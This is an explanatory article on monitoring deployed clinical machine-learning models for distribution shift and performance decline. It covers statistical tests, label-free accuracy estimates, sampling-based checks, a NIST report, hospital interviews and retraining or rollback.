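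A patient's record contains many measurements, and they can change together in ways that no single figure shows. One common test for such data, maximum mean discrepancy, uses a function k(a, b) that is high when two records are alike:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If old and new records come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If new records resemble each other more than they resemble old ones, the result rises. Dolin and colleagues warn that the result depends on choosing k well, and that such tests can easily miss changes when there are many measurements. The tests also assume that records are independent, which is not true of a hospital's records if the same patient appears several times.

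*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to past records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The researchers compared a model's predictions of death within two weeks for earlier and later patients, so they did not need to know who had died. The test detected changes in how often one hospital carried out two types of blood test. After those changes, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower. The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole Covid-19 period with earlier data, but a 14-day moving window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A short window catches brief changes, but it contains fewer patients, so it misses more small changes.

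### Harmless changes and invisible ones

Many changes in the data do no harm. Suppose a model flags every patient whose risk score is above 50. If new equipment raises healthy patients' scores from around 10 to around 20, a two-sample test will easily detect the change, but the model will make no extra mistakes. A much smaller rise, from 48 to 52, would cause the model to flag healthy patients.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, found harmless change in real hospital records. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths, then tested it on each half-year that followed. The data shifted, but performance fell little or not at all, so any alarm would have been false in practice. In a second experiment, they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52, then gave it a growing share of patients of other ages.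 Performance clearly fell, and all the monitoring methods they tried detected the problem.

Concept drift is more dangerous because it can happen without any change in the inputs. If a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, the patient data and the model's scores stay the same, but some of those scores are now wrong, and tests that look only at inputs and outputs can't detect this.

### The proposal to treat monitoring as hypothesis testing

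Dolin and colleagues proposed in 2025 that digital health should keep these questions apart, with a separate statistical test for each. The first test asks whether the data has changed at all. The second concerns performance M, such as accuracy, before release (t₀) and now (t₁):

H₀: M(t₀) − M(t₁) ≤ τ, against H₁: M(t₀) − M(t₁) > τ

The hospital chooses in advance the largest drop in performance it will tolerate, τ. It raises an alarm only if the data would be very unlikely had performance dropped by τ or less, which keeps the rate of false alarms below a known limit. A variant checks instead whether the model meets a fixed minimum level of performance. If the second test finds a decline, staff look for the patients it affects most and collect new diagnoses for them.

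The researchers want this to replace occasional manual checks, which tend to measure only averages. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Their paper is an argument and includes no experiments. It covers models that predict or diagnose, not language models.

A test that limits false alarms can still miss real declines. Suppose a model was 90% accurate before release and a hospital tolerates a drop of five points. The hospital checks 200 new cases and finds 82% right. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would score that low about 14% of the time, so the test raises no alarm, although the observed drop is eight points. With the same result in 1,000 cases, the chance is below 1% and the test raises an alarm. A hospital that fears a missed decline more than an interruption could instead keep the model only while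 there is good evidence that accuracy is above 85%. That would require checking more cases, since even 88% right in 200 would not be enough.

### Working without the right answers

The performance test needs correct answers for recent cases, which are the hardest thing to get. If a model predicts whether a patient will die within two weeks, the outcome may not be known until the two weeks are over. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Monitors therefore use substitute measures, each of which misses some kind of shift.

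| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating accuracy from confidence | Often too optimistic | Can be far off when rare cases become common | Fails |
| Flagging unfamiliar inputs, or abstaining on them | Works if the new inputs look different enough | Fails, because each input still looks familiar | Fails if the inputs look the same |
| Checking a random sample | Works | Works, but contains few cases of rare conditions | Works if the checkers apply the new right answers |

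The easiest way to estimate a model's accuracy without knowing the right answers is to use its own confidence. If it is 95%, 85%, 80% and 60% sure of its answers on four X-rays, it should get 3.2 of them right on average, an accuracy of 80%. Another method uses old cases with known answers to set a confidence threshold. If the model got 80% of the old cases right, the tester picks the confidence level that 80% of the old cases exceeded. If 65% of new cases exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

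Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, compared such estimates with true accuracy under 197 shifts, from blurred photographs to skin images from other clinics. Existing methods were off by 4.4 to 10.4 percentage points on average. The researchers' correction, which adjusts confidence separately for each category, reduced the error of one method from 4.5 points to 2.9. Errors were much larger under label shift, averaging 27 points, or 22 with the correction, when the new data contained only the two categories that had been rarest in training. This is probably because models trained on few examples of some categories mistake them for common ones and are too confident when they do.

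These estimates also depend on p(y|x) staying the same, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as a common assumption in the field. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that a model's biases grow under shift, and that an estimate based only on the model's outputs inherits them. It proposes combining the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and measuring how often the original model agrees with the combined predictions. This helps only where the two models do not make the same mistakes.

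Misdiagnosing the shift can make a model's estimates worse. In the earlier screening example, 11.6% of tests were positive, from which the clinic worked out that 2% of its patients were ill. Suppose a new scanner produces more false alarms and the share of positive tests rises to 20%. Using the same formula, the clinic would wrongly conclude that 12.5% of its patients were ill (π = (0.20 − 0.10)/0.80). It would tell patients with a positive result that they had a 56% chance of being ill, when the true figure had fallen to 9%. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites research in which this confusion worsened calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that such methods need a model that is still reasonably accurate on the new data, a condition that later work rarely mentions.

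### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

A system can also score how far each new input lies from the training data. For a single measurement x, the score could be (x − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations (σ) between x and the training average (μ). The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many measurements and accounts for how they vary together. This matters because a patient who is 150 cm tall and weighs 110 kg may be unusual even if neither figure is unusual alone.

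Nguyen and colleagues compared a score of this kind with other methods on three shifts known to harm performance. They gave each method 50 new cases without answers and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10%. The table shows the share of trials in which some of the methods detected the shift.

| Method | Heart patients at other hospitals | Re-collected CIFAR-10 photographs | Tissue slides from another hospital |
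|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar data | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Change in the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Disagreement among separately trained models | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The re-collected photographs look so much like the originals that the distance score detected the change no better than chance, although models make more mistakes on them. Detectron and the researchers' own method, D3M, look for disagreement between models instead. Detectron trains further models to disagree, much as Rosenfeld and Garg did for their error bound. D3M gets a similar signal from many slightly different versions of the model's last layer, so it does not need the training data after release. However, D3M's results were unstable, and its detection rates on the heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten repetitions.

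When a single input is flagged, the system can abstain and pass the case to a person. The share of abstentions is also worth watching, since a sudden rise suggests that something has changed. But abstention doesn't catch the errors the model is most confident about. Zhang (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, moved chest X-ray models from one dataset to another, and their AUC fell by 7 to 13 points. Zhang fitted temperature scaling, the standard correction for overconfidence, to the original data, but it had little effect on overall calibration. It also made the models more confident in their wrong answers in all four combinations of model and disease.

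Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 X-rays wrong, but abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%. If its confidence is below 80% on 60 of those 100, it abstains on them and the other 40 errors reach patients. If the correction raises its confidence above 80% on 20 of the 60, then 60 errors reach patients. A developer who checked only average calibration would not see this increase.

### Checking a sample

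Having doctors check a random sample is the only one of these methods that can reveal concept drift. The checking takes time, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the system is right in 90 of 100 checked cases, the margin of error is about six percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many cases.

A second model can stretch a small sample. It supplies provisional answers for all the unchecked cases, and the checked ones show how wrong those answers are:

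estimated error = error on unchecked cases, by provisional answers + (true error − error by provisional answers) on checked cases

Suppose the second model's provisional answers give an error rate of 12% on 1,500 unchecked cases. On 100 checked cases, they give 11%, but the true rate is 15%. The estimate adds this 4-point difference to the 12%, giving 16%. An inaccurate second model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, provided the checked cases are a random sample.

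Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested a method that combines data with and without known answers against two alternatives. At each step, an image classifier received one photograph with a known answer and 15 without, and the researchers gradually added noise to the pictures. The classifier's average error since the start passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only data with known answers raised it at about step 800. The method that used no known answers did not raise the alarm during the experiment.

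The second model therefore gives a real but modest gain, though the comparison comes from the combined method's inventors. The known answers helped more. The delay before the alarms was also longer than it appears from these numbers, because the method tracks the average since release, and a long good record hides a recent decline. In a second experiment, a small language model began at step 200 to receive questions it could not answer. The average passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. At one checked answer a day, the faster alarm would have come about ten months after the questions changed.

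### What practitioners report

In March 2026 the American government agency NIST published AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, in which Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collect such difficulties from people who run AI systems. The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the American testing centre was then called, held in 2025. The workshops brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

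The researchers sort monitoring into six kinds. Distribution shift falls mainly under functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended. Operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up. The other four cover how people interact with the system, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society.

Participants described gaps at every step of monitoring. Some asked whether anyone had set a performance baseline, and others wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. They lacked reliable correct answers to check outputs against, and one asked how to detect "when a model becomes stale". Few had planned for the extra work of tracking a system long enough to see a slow decline.

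According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the main contribution of AI 800-4 is to document problems and experts' views. AI 800-4 sets no standard for companies to meet and does not measure how common each problem is. Its passages on missing answers and drift rely partly on Dolin and colleagues, so the two documents are not independent evidence. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, before most of the experiments described here.

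Interviews in hospitals had similar findings. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers. Nearly all knew that models' performance declines, but none described a well-funded, structured system for catching it. A medical informatics chief said that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, and that the first improvement was to check once a year. Another interviewee recalled a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. The sample is small and weighted towards academic centres, but these probably monitor their models more than the average hospital does.

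Owens and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of time, and partly to the fact that several professions share the work and none is responsible for it. A hospital may also prefer not to look, because it is harder to hold an institution liable for harm it did not know about.

### Who sees the data

When one organisation develops a system and another uses it, neither has all the data needed to monitor it. A hospital has records of its own patients and, eventually, their diagnoses, but usually lacks the training data, which the developer holds. The developer may never receive data on the hospital's patients. One interviewee told Owens and colleagues that developers have no idea how well their models work at a small clinic in southern Idaho.

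General-purpose models can put more companies between the developer and the user. A company may build a chatbot on another firm's model and sell it to a bank, whose customers type the questions. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that model developers often learn how people use their models only if these intermediaries tell them. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent intermediaries from sharing this information, because the records of conversations contain personal data. Some employees also use AI through personal accounts, which their employer cannot see.

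A hospital can partly solve the problem by recording its own baseline during a silent trial or in the first weeks of use. The developer could also supply summary statistics of the training data without releasing patients' records. The hospital also needs to know when the developer updates the model, since a change in the outputs could come from either an update or a change in the patients. Running the same set of cases every week would help to separate the two, because any change in the answers to those cases would come from the system.

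### Retraining, rollback and withdrawal

The first response to an alarm should be to check for a simple fault. In the kidney trial, the main fault was a change in image format, and immediately retraining on the new images could have hidden it.

If conditions really have changed, the hospital can narrow the system's use while somebody repairs it. A model that has become unreliable for patients over 65 may still work for younger ones. Returning to an earlier version (rollback) is quick and helps when an update caused the problem. It does little when the patients have changed, because the earlier version was trained on even older data. The last resort is to withdraw the system, as the University of Michigan did when it paused its sepsis alerts in 2020. But models whose parameters anyone can download are "impossible to retract", as a participant in the NIST workshops pointed out.

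Retraining is the usual long-term remedy. Subasri and colleagues simulated it on their Toronto records from March 2019 to August 2020. A model retrained whenever the shift test raised an alarm did better than one retrained at fixed intervals and, during the pandemic, better than one never retrained. The best version was retrained on the most recent 60 days of data. The researchers caution that such settings need to be chosen separately for each task, and that hospitals still have to confirm the benefit in live use.

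The same study shows that retraining can make a model worse on data it used to handle well. Training the model for too long on recent data made it lose what it had learned from older data, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Adding more data from community hospitals made the model steadily worse at academic ones. A developer who tested the update only at the hospital that had complained would have missed this decline.

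Dolin and colleagues also object that models that update themselves continuously may adjust to random fluctuations and lose accuracy without anyone noticing. If such a model harms a patient, investigators may be unable to reconstruct the version that was running that day. A retrained model can also learn from the system's own effects. If doctors successfully treat the patients a model flags, the new records show high-risk patients recovering, and the next version may stop flagging similar patients.

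Developers can reduce these risks by testing each new version on both old and new data, separately for each hospital and patient group, before it replaces the old one. For a medical device, a change control plan can make that test a condition of the update. Developers can also keep the previous version ready so they can restore it if the test missed something. The new version needs its own baseline, because alarms set for the old version's outputs may be wrong for the new one.
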